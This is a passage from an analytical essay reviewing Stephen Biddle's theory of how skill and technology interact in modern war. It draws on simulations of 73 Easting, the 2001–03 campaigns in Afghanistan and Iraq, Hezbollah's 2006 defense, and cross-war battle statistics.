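When the Iraqis made neither error in the simulation, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Every Iraqi tank had its crew and stayed below ground until that crew saw a target. In the storm, the Americans therefore had nothing to shoot at until they were close enough for the Iraqis to see them, even though American sights could have picked out an exposed tank from far away.

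Correcting only one Iraqi error made almost no difference in the simulations. When the tanks were well hidden but had no crews in them, they could not shoot back, and the Americans drove up and destroyed them at short range. When the crews were alert but their tanks were on the surface, they could not see through the sand, and the Americans destroyed them from a distance. Either advantage alone let the Americans destroy the brigade with few losses.

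The effect of each change depended on the other conditions of the battle, so neither the thermal sights nor the warning had a fixed value. Better Iraqi positions alone raised American losses by three vehicles, and a warning alone left them about the same, but the two together raised losses by more than 40. Removing the thermal sights raised American losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both errors, and by 37 when the Iraqis had received a warning.

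The last row shows a less skilled attacker. The Americans kept all their equipment and the Iraqis made both errors, but the regiment arrived as a straggling column of nine small groups, each three kilometers behind the one before. Each group could still kill at long range, but none could kill enough Iraqis before the survivors came within sight and began to hit back.

### How far to trust the model

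The simulation's losses were reassuringly close to the real ones, but its American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real tanks fired about 125. Christenson and Zirkle explain that they lacked data on the newest ammunition and had included empty sandpiles as false targets. Their figures are averages of only three runs. They assumed that every Iraqi vehicle was in working order, although analysts disagreed about how many vehicles air strikes had already knocked out, and they left out the Iraqi counterattacks. These limitations do not overturn a difference as large as that between 2 and 50, but they make a difference such as that between 2 and 5 too small to interpret.

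The behavior of the simulated Americans is more doubtful. They kept to the historical routes in every case, however badly the fight was going. Biddle defends this by reporting that McMaster said he would have used the same plan with or without the changes. But McMaster's statement doesn't address what the regiment would have done after losing its first ten vehicles to an enemy it could barely see. Its orders were to find the main defenses and hold them in place for the divisions behind it. A real commander would probably have stopped and called for artillery long before losing 70 percent of the force, so "almost 50" is better read as the losses the regiment would have taken if it had pressed on regardless.

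The label "error-free" also needs care, because Janus gives every crew American standards of gunnery and discipline unless the operator specifies otherwise. The simulated Iraqis therefore shot much better than the real ones even in the historical case, and correcting the two remaining errors made them something close to an American brigade with Iraqi tanks. Better-dug positions and a working radio alone would not have made the real Iraqis that capable. The type of position also mattered. The Army's own analysts simulated the battle with Iraqi tanks dug in up to the turret but never fully hidden, and their results were much closer to those for a half-corrected defense.

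Christenson and Zirkle used the model to ask different questions and put more emphasis on the superior American sights, which they found were a major cause of the result. In clear weather, when the sights gave much less advantage, the two sides lost nearly equal numbers of vehicles. When both sides had thermal sights in the storm, the Iraqis destroyed almost two vehicles for each one they lost. When the Iraqi vehicles also faced the attack squarely, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. The clear-weather run leaves out the aircraft and helicopters that would have flown on a clear day, so it is weak evidence of how the war would have gone. But it shows that the storm helped the attacker, much as fog had on the Somme in 1918, although in 1991 only the Americans had the equipment to see through the weather.

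These runs are compatible with Biddle's account, since he too says that the technology was necessary. They are harder to reconcile with what he suspected a year later in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it no better than they used their own. The simulated Iraqis did far better once they had American sights. But they also had American-quality crews, which the real Iraqis did not, so the runs cannot settle whether Biddle's guess is right.

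### From one battle to a general rule

These results led Biddle to the skill-technology interaction, which he later put at the center of *Military Power*. He supported it by comparing broadly similar mistakes across the century, which became more damaging with each new generation of weapons. The Germans who exploited British errors in March 1918 advanced on foot with light machine guns effective to less than 100 meters, and they took heavy losses in breaking through. In 1967, the Egyptian army's errors exposed it to tanks that could hit targets at 500 to 1,000 meters and to aircraft with unguided bombs, and it collapsed within days. By 1991, a tank could kill with its first shot at 3,000 meters, day or night.

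A tank properly dug into the earth is still almost as hard to see and hit as before. Biddle therefore called technology a wedge, meaning that it widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. He expected results to vary more from war to war, depending on the enemy, while proponents of the revolution thesis expected quick victories with few losses to become normal.

The simulations support the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. They show that a defender's mistakes do it more harm when the attacker has better equipment. Showing that equipment matters little against a skilled defender would also call for a run in which the Iraqis made neither error and the Americans had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy, and *Victory Misunderstood* reports no such run. When the simulated Iraqis made neither error, the fully equipped regiment lost almost 50 of its roughly 68 armored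 vehicles, so with older equipment it could have lost at most another 20 or so. This limits how much the equipment could have helped, but 20 vehicles is still more than a quarter of the force.

Biddle used the hypothesis to argue against cutting training to pay for new weapons. Faster modernization would help the United States most against enemies it could already beat easily, and least against the ones it had reason to fear. A less skilled American army could also lose badly to an opponent that bought good weapons and learned to use them. He added that nobody knew how to rebuild a skilled army quickly, or whether it could be done faster than buying equipment. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) later applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, and concluded that soldiers' skills would matter more as these weapons arrived.

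### The replies of 1997

The journal *International Security* published the article and, a year later, three replies and a short rejoinder. Biddle's longer *Commentary* answers the replies point by point. It is often sharp, and it naturally presents the critics' arguments in the form he thought he could rebut.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that Biddle had built a theory of war on a computer model of one short engagement. They attributed the outcome to situation awareness, or how well each side knew what was happening around it, and to friction, the nineteenth-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Biddle replied that the simulations took up about eight of his forty pages, and that he had first argued for the theory from other evidence and then used them to test it. He found their alternative too vague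 to test and a poor fit for their own examples. Iraqi attacks at Khafji and the Burqan oil field had surprised Coalition troops, but the Iraqis lost heavily in both.

Biddle was right that the situation awareness theory, as he reports it, gives no way to tell in advance which side has more awareness. But the theory conflicts with his own explanation less than either side suggested. An Iraqi crew that mistakes a tank attack for an air raid is a fair example of poor situation awareness, and Biddle acknowledged that accurate perception of the battlefield is one of the things good soldiers with good equipment achieve.

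The dispute over air power was more substantial. According to Biddle, Keaney (1997) argued in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict* that bombing had left the Iraqis unable to move, coordinate or achieve even local success, and that 73 Easting was one of few places where they had massed for a fight. Mahnken and Watts also blamed the bombing for much of the Iraqis' poor performance. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqis had moved about five divisions into the path of VII Corps after the ground war began. The brigade at 73 Easting had only about 100 of the blocking force's 1,200 armored vehicles, and the other battles against that force went much the same way. Bombing also does not explain the Iraqis' incompetence, such as their engineers' failure to dig proper tank positions. They had shown incompetence for years against Iran, where they faced hardly any threat from the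 air.

This seems a good answer to the claim that air power created the Iraqi errors, but a weaker one to the claim that air power mattered more than Biddle allowed. In the simulations, air supremacy matters mainly because it keeps Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. The simulations do not measure what weeks of bombing did to the army's morale, or to the divisions that gave up without a fight. Biddle did not need them to, since he was explaining why the Iraqis who resisted did so little damage. But the Coalition's total losses were so low partly because many of the hundreds of thousands of Iraqis facing it did not resist at all.

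In the most interesting objection, Daryl Press argued that the victory was overdetermined, meaning that either superior skill or superior technology alone would have been enough. For skill, he cited Burqan, where Marines with light vehicles threw back an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi Al Batin, where the Iraqis fought American tanks at very short range and still could not stop them. He inferred from this that the M1's armor made it nearly invulnerable, however skilled the defender.

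Biddle answered that Burqan showed only that defense is easier than attack. In 1973, an Israeli force with much older weapons had beaten off an Iraqi armored division without loss. The Coalition mostly attacked prepared positions, which normally causes far heavier losses than defending. Press had noted that the Marines at Burqan also counterattacked, but they struck Iraqis who were on the move or forming up in the open.

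At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, but Biddle did not accept this as a test of how skilled defenders would perform. The Iraqis destroyed four M1s there by hitting them where the armor was thinner, and good defenders try to get such shots. In the Second World War, about 70 percent of German gunfire hits on American Sherman tanks struck the sides or rear. VII Corps also sent about as many thinly armored Bradleys as M1s into close combat, and losing even a tenth of the Bradleys would have changed the casualty figures completely.

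Biddle is more convincing on the facts of the two battles, but he and Press were also explaining different things. Press wanted to explain why the war was so one-sided, and he put it in the same class as the 1967 war. Biddle wanted to explain why the loss rate was less than a tenth of the 1967 rate. He argued that an unprecedented result needs an unprecedented cause, which Press's theory did not supply. This principle counts against skill as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out technology as the only cause, because the technology of 1991 was new. To rule that out, Biddle still needs the comparisons and simulations, which have their own limits.

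The Coalition's victory was quite plausibly overdetermined. Even in the worst simulated case, as Keaney also pointed out, one Iraqi brigade badly damaged a scouting force that had several divisions coming up behind it. Biddle replied that if every leading unit had lost 70 percent of its vehicles, American casualties would have been radically higher whether or not the following units broke through. That is true, but it doesn't show that the Coalition would have lost. According to *Biddle*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on his book *Military Power*, he later accepted that the Coalition's technology would probably have won it the war regardless of any advantage in force employment, and he attributed the low casualties to the two together.

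So in this war force employment probably determined how many casualties the coalition took, but technology could have brought victory without it. Anyone who uses 1991 as an analogy for what AGI might do to a weaker opponent has to say whether they mean the victory or the coalition's casualties. The casualties mattered, since expected casualties had become a political issue in Washington in the autumn of 1990 and helped persuade the administration to send a second army corps and go around the Iraqi flank.

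## Afghanistan in 2001–02 and Iraq in 2003

Biddle studied both campaigns and concluded that neither justified cutting the troops who fight at close quarters, though both seemed to support the Pentagon's program of "transformation", which favored speed, information and long-range precision weapons over large ground forces. In late 2001 the Taliban lost Afghanistan within about two months to local rebels with American air support. In the spring of 2003 a force much smaller than the one used in the 1991 Gulf War overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks.

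### Air strikes for a local army

Unlike a conventional invasion, the operation against the Taliban used small CIA teams to support Afghan rebels. FPRI's *The Rise and Fall of Afghanistan's Local Defense Forces* (2025) explains that Army special forces soldiers went with them to give pilots the exact coordinates of targets. This combination of special forces, precision weapons and a local ally became known as the Afghan model.

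When American bombing began on October 7, years of civil war had led to a stalemate, and the main rebel coalition, the Northern Alliance, held only about 15 percent of the country. By November 13 the rebels had taken Mazar-e-Sharif and Kabul. On December 6 the Taliban's leaders fled Kandahar, their last stronghold.

Advocates of the Afghan model concluded that aircraft had done most of the killing and that almost any militia would therefore be an adequate ally. If they were right, the United States could use the model nearly anywhere, since most of its enemies have local enemies of their own. Skeptics thought Afghanistan was too unusual to copy. Even Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary and a leading proponent of transformation, found it hard to imagine another case like it.

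Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, disagreed with both camps. He interviewed 46 American participants, from sergeants to a major general, and inspected the site of the last big battle. He found that most defections came after the Taliban had started losing, which counted against the skeptics' point about the Afghan custom of changing sides. The skeptics were right that the Afghan Taliban were poorly trained, but foreign fighters, especially al-Qaeda's, were better trained and more determined. These foreigners made up less than a quarter of the regime's troops but did much of the fighting in the most important battles.

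### How the defenders learned to hide

In October the Afghan Taliban lined up along ridge crests, where they stood out against the sky. They parked vehicles in the open and climbed out of their positions to look at bomb craters while American observers were still watching. At Bishqab on October 21, the observers picked out targets from 8 to 10 kilometers away, and bombs destroyed whatever the observers could see.

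The defenders adapted within weeks, though unevenly, because their units communicated poorly. Some were smearing mud on their vehicles by October 22. But on November 18, a Taliban column drove up an open road toward Tarin Kowt in the south, where few fighters had experienced the bombing. The local militia was ready to abandon the town, but American aircraft wrecked the column.

The decisive battle in the north took place on November 5 at the hamlet of Bai Beche, where al-Qaeda fighters held a Soviet-built trench system with overhead cover. The Americans knew how far the trenches extended but could not find every position in them, so aircraft bombed the whole system for more than two days. Enough defenders survived to drive back the first charge by the cavalry of General Abdul Rashid Dostum, a Northern Alliance commander.

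The Americans then called for more strikes and told the cavalry to prepare for another attempt. Dostum's men took this as an order to attack and set off just as aircraft released several laser-guided bombs. The bombs landed seconds before the horses arrived. The riders galloped through the smoke and came out behind the defenders, who fled to avoid encirclement. The Taliban had sent all their available reserves to Bai Beche and had none left to form another line.

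Like a creeping barrage in 1918, the charge worked because the defenders had no time to recover between the explosions and the assault. Biddle counts it as a case of a capable ally beating a capable enemy. But the timing was an accident that neither the Americans nor the Afghans would have dared to plan, so the charge's success is weak evidence that Dostum's troops were skilled.

A better comparison comes from the fighting along Highway 4, south of Kandahar, in early December. Al-Qaeda fighters hid there in culverts and burned-out vehicles and went undetected until they opened fire. Others used dry streambeds to approach within 100 to 200 meters of the Americans and their allies. On December 5, at the Arghestan Bridge, an Afghan faction that an American officer called "an armed mob" attacked a dug-in al-Qaeda position. Its men bunched together in the open and failed repeatedly, despite American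 air support. A second faction took over the next day. Its soldiers used the terrain for cover, fired to protect one another as they moved, timed their advances to follow the air strikes, and captured the position.

The enemy, the ground and the source of air support were the same on both days, so comparing them is the closest thing in the campaign to an experiment on the ally's skill. The comparison is imperfect because the second faction attacked defenders who had already endured a day of assaults and bombing, and because the Taliban leadership fled Kandahar that night.

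### Operation Anaconda

In March 2002, American commanders located a large group of al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Before attacking, they concentrated every available surveillance system on a ten-by-ten-kilometer area. The search found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions the Americans eventually identified, and most of the fire that hit American troops came from positions they had not known about.

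That figure is imprecise. The Americans may never have found some of the positions, in which case the search missed more than the figure suggests. But al-Qaeda sent reinforcements into the valley during the battle, so some positions may have been empty when the search took place.

The fighters hid under overhanging rock, stayed off the radio and moved in small groups dressed like local herdsmen. Biddle did not expect any sensor in the near future to reliably find such people from a distance. The most dependable way to find them was to send infantry toward something the fighters had to defend and watch where the shots came from. The infantry then needed covering fire and skilled movement to reach the positions it had found.

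An Afghan force under General Mohammed Zia was supposed to clear three villages in the valley. Fire from the mountainsides pinned it down, and it withdrew. Two battalions of American infantry joined the attack, with special forces from seven nations. On March 2 some of the infantry landed by helicopter almost on top of a hidden position on a hill called Objective Ginger. They spent much of the day under fire, and helicopters took them out that night. American troops fought their way back toward the hill over the next ten days while aircraft bombed it. When they arrived, al-Qaeda fighters still on the hill fired at them. Five craters from satellite-guided bombs surrounded one command post, but its garrison held out until the infantry overran it.

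Biddle said that a sensor able to find its targets however well they hide would overturn the modern system. In Anaconda, the best sensors of 2002 fell well short of that. Mountains favor the defender, but Biddle argued that most countries offer enough cover for a skilled army. Even on the Goodwood battlefield, which was good tank country, more than 80 percent of the one-kilometer squares now contain some forest or buildings.

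### The case for the Afghan model

Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005), in *Winning With Allies*, argued that military planners had been wrong to dismiss the model. About fifty American special forces soldiers had done what planners thought would take 50,000 ground troops. They also argued that the model gave the United States more leverage in war and diplomacy, and eased the transition to stability and democracy by leaving local allies in charge. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 counts against the last claim, though many other decisions contributed to it.

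The comparison of fifty soldiers with 50,000 shows how many troops the Americans saved, but it does not show that ground troops had become unnecessary, because Afghans supplied them. The Taliban and the Northern Alliance together had some 60,000 to 80,000 soldiers before the Americans arrived. Biddle (2005) agreed in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, published in the same journal issue, that the model could be extremely lethal without American ground forces, provided the allies roughly matched their enemies in skill and motivation. The two sides therefore differ mainly over what happens when the ally is clearly worse than the enemy.

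Afghanistan offers few such cases beyond the first day at the Arghestan Bridge and General Zia's failure in Anaconda. Biddle adds two from Vietnam. In 1971 the South Vietnamese attacked into Laos with American air support and suffered heavy losses against experienced defenders. In 1972 they stopped an offensive by North Vietnamese troops who were new to large armored attacks. Biddle concedes that the results could also differ because the South Vietnamese were attacking in the first case and defending in the second, since air power is more effective against troops who have to move.

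His account of Bai Beche partly supports his opponents on this point. American aircraft caught Taliban reserves on the open road and slaughtered them. Air power can thus weaken a defense in depth even when pilots cannot find the hidden trenches, and a mediocre ally might then win because the defenders could not reinforce the line.

Andres and colleagues cited Iraq as well as Afghanistan, and their strongest evidence is the 2003 war in northern Iraq. Iraq had 13 divisions there. A small number of American special forces teams fought alongside Kurdish rebels. Though lightly armed and far outnumbered, they called in air strikes and defeated both regular and Republican Guard divisions. An American airborne brigade also deployed to the north but did little of the fighting. A few months before the war, Biddle had judged the Kurds even less skilled than the Iraqi army and warned that the model would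 probably not work in Iraq without substantial American or allied ground forces.

He can reply that the coalition did send such forces, which were destroying the regime from the south, and that many Iraqi soldiers did not want to fight for it. His condition covers motivation as well as skill, so even poorly trained Kurds could be a match for demoralized Iraqis. But bombing can destroy an enemy's motivation. If an ally counts as good enough once air strikes have made the enemy want to go home, the condition becomes much easier to meet and much harder to test. An analyst who wanted to forecast with it would have to judge both sides' motivation before the bombing starts.

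### Why the invasion of Iraq cost so little

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many people feared a siege of Baghdad, burning oil fields and chemical attacks. None of these happened, and the coalition lost fewer than one in 2,300 of its troops before Saddam fell. Officials and analysts credited speed, precision and situation awareness. In their view, the coalition advanced too fast for the Iraqis to destroy their oil fields or organize a defense of the cities, and precise weapons and good information let it destroy their army from a distance.

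Biddle presented his first findings to Congress in October 2003, in a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). His full 2007 study draws on 176 interviews with participants from both sides. The Iraqi interviews matter because a failed demolition looks much the same from outside whether the defenders ran out of time or never tried. Captured officers had reason to tell the Americans that they had not wanted to fight, but the physical evidence from the oil fields supports their accounts.

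The key sections of the Rumaila field in southern Iraq had 250 wells. The Iraqis had prepared 22 of them for demolition and detonated nine, although they had more than 48 hours between the start of the war and the Marines' capture of the field. They held the Kirkuk field in the north for more than three weeks and destroyed nothing. Someone had piled dirt around several wells to protect them from the fighting. The oil fields would probably have been in much the same condition if the advance had been slower. If the Iraqis had wired the wells properly, they could have blown them up within seconds, and even a faster advance could not have prevented it.

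Speed did not prevent fighting in Iraq's cities, because paramilitaries were waiting there and the coalition had to go in to remove the regime. Two armored raids into Baghdad killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 paramilitaries. In Basra, some British tanks survived seven to nine hits each from rocket-propelled grenades. Many Iraqis therefore got close enough to shoot, which means precision weapons had not destroyed them at long range.

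Situation awareness was also less complete than its advocates suggested. Robert Scales, a retired general who testified alongside Biddle, described a commander who knew the location of nearly every tank in one Iraqi division but met fighters on foot and in pickup trucks. He reached Baghdad with plenty of antitank rounds and hardly any machine-gun ammunition.

### What the Iraqis did wrong in 2003

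Biddle attributes the coalition's low losses largely to Iraqi mistakes that its weapons could exploit. The paramilitaries charged tanks across open ground and mostly ignored the less protected supply and command vehicles. Iraqi marksmanship was poor. The regime kept its best troops, the Republican Guard, out of the cities, where the terrain would have helped them most.

Many Iraqi regular soldiers had gone home. One battalion began with 520 men, lost 90 to desertion before the bombing started and was down to 150 when its commander surrendered. The early desertions cannot have been a response to the speed of the advance. In one case speed may have strengthened resistance. An American supply convoy took a wrong turn at Nasiriyah and drove into an ambush, and Biddle found signs that the ambush's success encouraged Iraqi soldiers to stay and fight when they had planned to desert.

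Desertion does not explain every one-sided battle, however. At a position the Americans called Objective Montgomery, a cavalry troop with seven tanks and six Bradleys beat a full-strength Republican Guard battalion. The Iraqis had 20 T-72 tanks and about 100 infantry in prepared positions.

Biddle concluded from such cases, as he had from the 1991 Gulf War, that the coalition's technology and the gap in skill together produced the low losses. He told Congress that almost any one of the main technological advantages, such as armor or firepower, would have been enough against an enemy this unskilled.

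His main counterfactual keeps the coalition as it was and gives the Iraqis better skills. It is a thought experiment, whereas his work on 73 Easting used simulation. One of his benchmarks is a series of mock urban battles in which Marine infantry took about 100 casualties to defeat 160 defenders. At that rate, clearing 1,000 to 2,000 competent fighters from Baghdad would have caused roughly 600 to 1,250 casualties. That estimate is probably too high for an attacker with tanks. At the hearing, the committee's chairman recounted a wounded Marine's story from Nasiriyah, where fighters inside buildings had pinned down his unit. Two tanks arrived and began knocking down the walls, and the fighters surrendered within ten minutes.

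Biddle also considered what would have happened if the Iraqis had attacked the coalition's long supply lines, which they hardly touched before April 9. Insurgents later showed how vulnerable those lines were.

Biddle found no Iraqi unit that used terrain as well as al-Qaeda had in Afghanistan, so the 2003 war could not test the main counterfactual, that a more skilled enemy would have inflicted heavier losses. He could document what the Iraqis did badly, but his evidence about a more skilled enemy had to come from exercises and other wars.

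### Which claims for transformation survive

Biddle's evidence contradicts the claims that speed saved the oil fields and that speed and precision made close combat unnecessary. It also undermines the inference that an equally small force would beat a more skilled army with as few losses. The casualty figures give little support to that inference, because the coalition's loss rate was slightly higher than in 1991 despite twelve more years of progress in sensors and guided weapons. However, conquering a country is harder than expelling an army from Kuwait.

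In his study, Biddle does not dispute several other gains from the new weapons. Andrew Krepinevich, a defense analyst who took a more favorable view of precision warfare than Biddle did, told the House Armed Services Committee that American aircraft had dropped 210,000 unguided bombs in 1991 and 5,000 in 2003. The number of tactical strike aircraft fell from about 1,600 to 640. Precision also let the coalition attack the regime while sparing much of the country's infrastructure.

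Biddle's opponents did not deny that Iraq was a weak enemy either. Krepinevich thought that the German army of 1940 would have easily beaten the Iraqi army of 2003. Hosmer's *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak* (2007), a RAND study sponsored by the Air Force, also treated Iraqi weakness as a central fact to explain. The two sides disagreed about how far to plan on facing such weak enemies again. Biddle again advised against cutting training to buy new equipment faster, and now warned against cutting troops as well.

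## Which armies can fight this way: Hezbollah in 2006 and statistics from many wars

Three years after the fall of Baghdad, the Israeli army fought an enemy that hid much better than Saddam Hussein's divisions had. Hezbollah, a Shiite party and militia in Lebanon, ambushed an Israeli patrol on July 12, 2006 and captured two soldiers. Israel responded with air strikes and then a ground invasion. In 34 days it flew about 5,000 strike missions and lost 119 soldiers. Hezbollah probably had fewer than 7,000 fighters in southern Lebanon and lost an estimated 650 to 750 of them, but it still fired 220 rockets into Israel on the last day of the war. If a militia could learn even part of the modern system, why have many states not learned it, and do the armies that learn it win more often?

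### How Hezbollah fought

In *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle and Friedman (2008) drew on interviews with 36 Israeli officers to judge whether Hezbollah had fought like guerrillas or like a conventional army. They looked for behavior that an opponent could observe, such as how long firefights lasted and how often the defenders counterattacked. Guerrillas who want only to inflict losses usually fire and leave, while soldiers who want to keep a hill have to stay.

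Hezbollah's fighters often stayed in their positions. At the Shaked outpost, near the border, 20 of them held a hilltop for more than 12 hours, until the Israelis had killed them all. The fighting in the town of Bint Jubayl lasted more than four days. In At Tayyibah, the garrison lost 20 of its 30 fighters before it received an order to withdraw.

Hezbollah fighters also tried to retake ground. On July 20, between 15 and 30 of them attacked an Israeli company in a group of buildings at Marun ar Ras. They split into two groups, opened fire from 40 meters while others covered them from a school, and kept advancing until the fighting was hand to hand. Biddle and Friedman describe several such counterattacks, all of which failed to recover the ground and none of which was larger than a platoon (a few dozen soldiers).

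Most civilians had fled the border villages before Israeli troops arrived, and the great majority of Hezbollah's fighters wore uniforms. The fighters therefore hid mainly behind terrain and buildings rather than among the population. Some houses near the border had thicker walls on the side facing Israel. In one village, Israeli infantry came within 50 to 100 meters of defenders without seeing them, and in another, tanks drove beneath the windows from which Hezbollah then opened fire. The defenders usually let the leading troops pass and waited for a larger group.

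Biddle and Friedman infer that Hezbollah fought this way to protect its rockets. Its long-range launchers were large and few, and on July 13 Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 50 of them in 34 minutes. Short-range rockets were much easier to hide from aircraft, but they had to stay near the border, where Israeli soldiers could reach them. A ground defense could delay those soldiers while Hezbollah kept firing. This fits what Hezbollah did, but the Israeli officers could describe only its behavior, not its plans.

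Hezbollah was much worse at coordinating larger forces. It kept no large reserve to send toward an Israeli advance, and it seldom combined mortars with missiles and rifles against the same target. When the Israelis outflanked a defensive line, the defenders typically kept fighting in place or withdrew instead of turning to form a new line. Hezbollah's rifle fire was also inaccurate.

Hezbollah's guided antitank missiles were its most dangerous weapon, but their effect depended heavily on the target. One report credited them with more than 50 of the 119 Israeli deaths. In the Saluqi valley on August 12, they hit 11 tanks in an ambush that killed 12 soldiers. Yet crews there fired about a dozen missiles at a time to get one or two hits, because Israeli vehicles dodged and made smoke. Outside At Tayyibah that night, Hezbollah fired more than a dozen missiles at a formation of over 15 tanks.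 Three hit, all on tanks that were standing still.

### What the Lebanon war adds

Biddle and Friedman conclude that Hezbollah fought about as conventionally as some state armies have. It used cover better than Iraq's Republican Guard did in 1991 or 2003, and it inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any of Israel's Arab state opponents in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. The casualty comparison is biased in favor of small forces, because large armies have many soldiers in supply units or in sectors with no fighting. Hezbollah also lost roughly six fighters for every Israeli soldier it killed.

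Other accounts of the war put more weight on Israeli failings. Matthews blames poorly understood theories of warfare, heavy reliance on air power, and ground troops who were unprepared for this fight after years of counterinsurgency in Gaza and the West Bank. MERIP's *Drawing the Wrong Lessons from Israel's 2006 War* (2010) likewise faults a doctrine, borrowed from the Pentagon, of relying on aircraft and precision weapons to achieve strategic goals without a traditional ground offensive.

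These explanations are compatible with Biddle's theory, which is about the skill of both sides. But they make Israeli casualties a poor measure of Hezbollah's skill, since a better-prepared attacker might have lost fewer people against the same defense. The interviews are more useful because they record what the defenders did, though they come from only one side, and officers may be inclined to overrate the enemy after a hard campaign.

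### Which armed groups can do it

Biddle returned to the question in *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), which studies five armed groups. The book draws on 137 interviews about campaigns in Croatia, Israel, Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle*. New Books Network's *Nonstate Warfare*, which accompanies an interview with Biddle, summarizes his theory. The more a group's leaders believe they have at stake, and the stronger its institutions, the more it will fight the way people expect states to, by concentrating its forces, using heavy weapons and holding or seizing ground.

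Hezbollah scored high on both. Its leaders thought that losing to Israel would destroy its reason for existing. An elected council appointed its secretary-general and oversaw its military and political work, and people obeyed the office more than the person who held it. Such obedience matters in a defense because some units have to take heavy losses so that others can hold. A warlord whose power depends on a personal following has good reason to keep those followers out of such a fight, even if their fighting would help the common cause.

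An analyst can judge stakes and institutions before a war starts, which helps answer the charge that Biddle infers skill from victory. But the theory predicts only how a group will try to fight, and Hezbollah's clumsy counterattacks show that a group can try a method and carry it out badly. With only five groups, it is also hard to separate the effects of the two causes, especially if leaders with a lot at stake tend to build strong institutions. *Nonstate Warfare*, the Australian Army Research Centre's review of the book, predicts that groups will use modern weapons in increasingly state-like ways if their internal politics allow it.

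### Why rulers may not want a skilled army

States face their own political obstacle, because the modern system needs independent junior officers and rulers may fear that such officers will organize a coup. In *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World*, Biddle and Zirkle (1996) had already linked this conflict to how well poorer states use advanced weapons, with the air defenses of Iraq and North Vietnam as their cases.

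The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge developed the idea into a general theory of authoritarian armies. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) compares armies on four kinds of policy.

| | Army built to fight other states | Army built to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | On merit, shown in training or war | Capable officers risk demotion or punishment |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Restricted |
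| Command | One clear chain, with many decisions left to the field | Convoluted and heavily centralized |
| Information | Units share it with one another and with leaders | Rulers block sharing |

Each policy in the right-hand column makes a coup harder but also makes the modern system less workable. Tanks, infantry and artillery must train together to learn to work together, but a large exercise also assembles the people and weapons that a coup would need. Barring officers from talking freely to neighboring units makes it harder for them to conspire, but also harder to warn those units of an attack. As long as the judgment has to come from officers, rather than from something like AI, a ruler cannot have an army skilled enough to fight this way without also risking a coup.

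James Quinlivan suggested in earlier work that rulers who fear coups encourage technical expertise, because expert officers understand how risky a coup is. Talmadge argues that such rulers often suppress it. The two views may partly concern different skills, since a ruler might safely train radar technicians while keeping tank brigades from practicing together.

Talmadge proposes judging the risk of a coup in advance by the strength of a regime's political institutions and its history of conflict with the army. If the institutions are weak and the history is bad, fear of a coup usually outweighs even a serious foreign threat. If that fear is absent, the regime is free to build a capable army, but it may leave the army weak unless it has a dangerous neighbor or wants territory.

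The main illustration is Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both halves were authoritarian, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies, yet the North came close to the left-hand column and the South did not. The South's failure is hard to explain by a lack of danger, since the North was trying to conquer it. Talmadge calls the comparison a plausibility probe, meaning a first check on whether a theory deserves fuller testing. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) adds Iran and Iraq in their war of 1980–88, and shows that these policies can change over time and differ between units of the same army. This makes it harder to attribute poor fighting to national culture, which all the units share and which changes slowly.

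Ethnic division may be another obstacle. *ISSF Roundtable 12-11* (H-Diplo/ISSF, 2021) discusses Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies*, a study of how social divisions affect fighting power. One contributor notes that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to the subject.

### Counting battles

Military analysts commonly compare large numbers of battles using the loss-exchange ratio, which is one side's casualties divided by the other's. It distinguishes between victories that a list of winners would treat as the same. The United States won the 1991 Gulf War with a ratio below 0.03, while the Soviet Union won its 1939–40 war against Finland with a ratio above 5.

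For *Military Power*, Biddle calculated such ratios from a US Army database. Army analysts had put the battle data into machine-readable form in the mid-1980s, and a follow-up study corrected omissions and inconsistencies, according to the University of Virginia Library's *CAA Database of Battles 1990*. Biddle cleaned the data further, which left 381 battles from only 18 of the century's 46 interstate wars. The United States, Germany or Israel fought in 85 percent of the battles.

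The database does not record force employment, so Biddle looked for the overall pattern that should appear if skill and technology interact. Loss ratios should have spread out over the century, with more lopsided battles at both extremes, and weapons should not have steadily favored attackers or defenders. He found the results broadly consistent with this pattern and hard to reconcile with the standard theories.

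The ratios could have spread out partly because the compilers recorded different kinds of wars in different periods. Germany's battles end in 1945 and Israel's begin in 1948, so the later part of the database has more fights between a skilled army and a much weaker one. Biddle's theory would predict lopsided results in those later battles, but so would a theory that credits Israeli and American equipment.

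Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, used the same data to ask why democracies seem to fight well. They found that the advantage came largely from traits that tend to accompany democracy: better human capital (roughly, the population's education and skills), harmonious civil-military relations, and a Western cultural background. The first two fit Biddle's account of what the modern system needs. Western culture is harder to interpret because it could stand for almost anything Western countries share, including wealth.

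Grauer and Horowitz (2012) ran a more direct test in *What Determines Military Victory?* They coded the methods that armies used in battle and found that those using the modern system were more likely to win. For each war they chose a decisive battle, and the only outcome they recorded was who won it. Coding methods directly avoids Biddle's reliance on indirect indicators, but the study depends on two kinds of judgment. A researcher has to decide from histories how fully an army used the system, and can identify the decisive battle only by knowing how the war ended.

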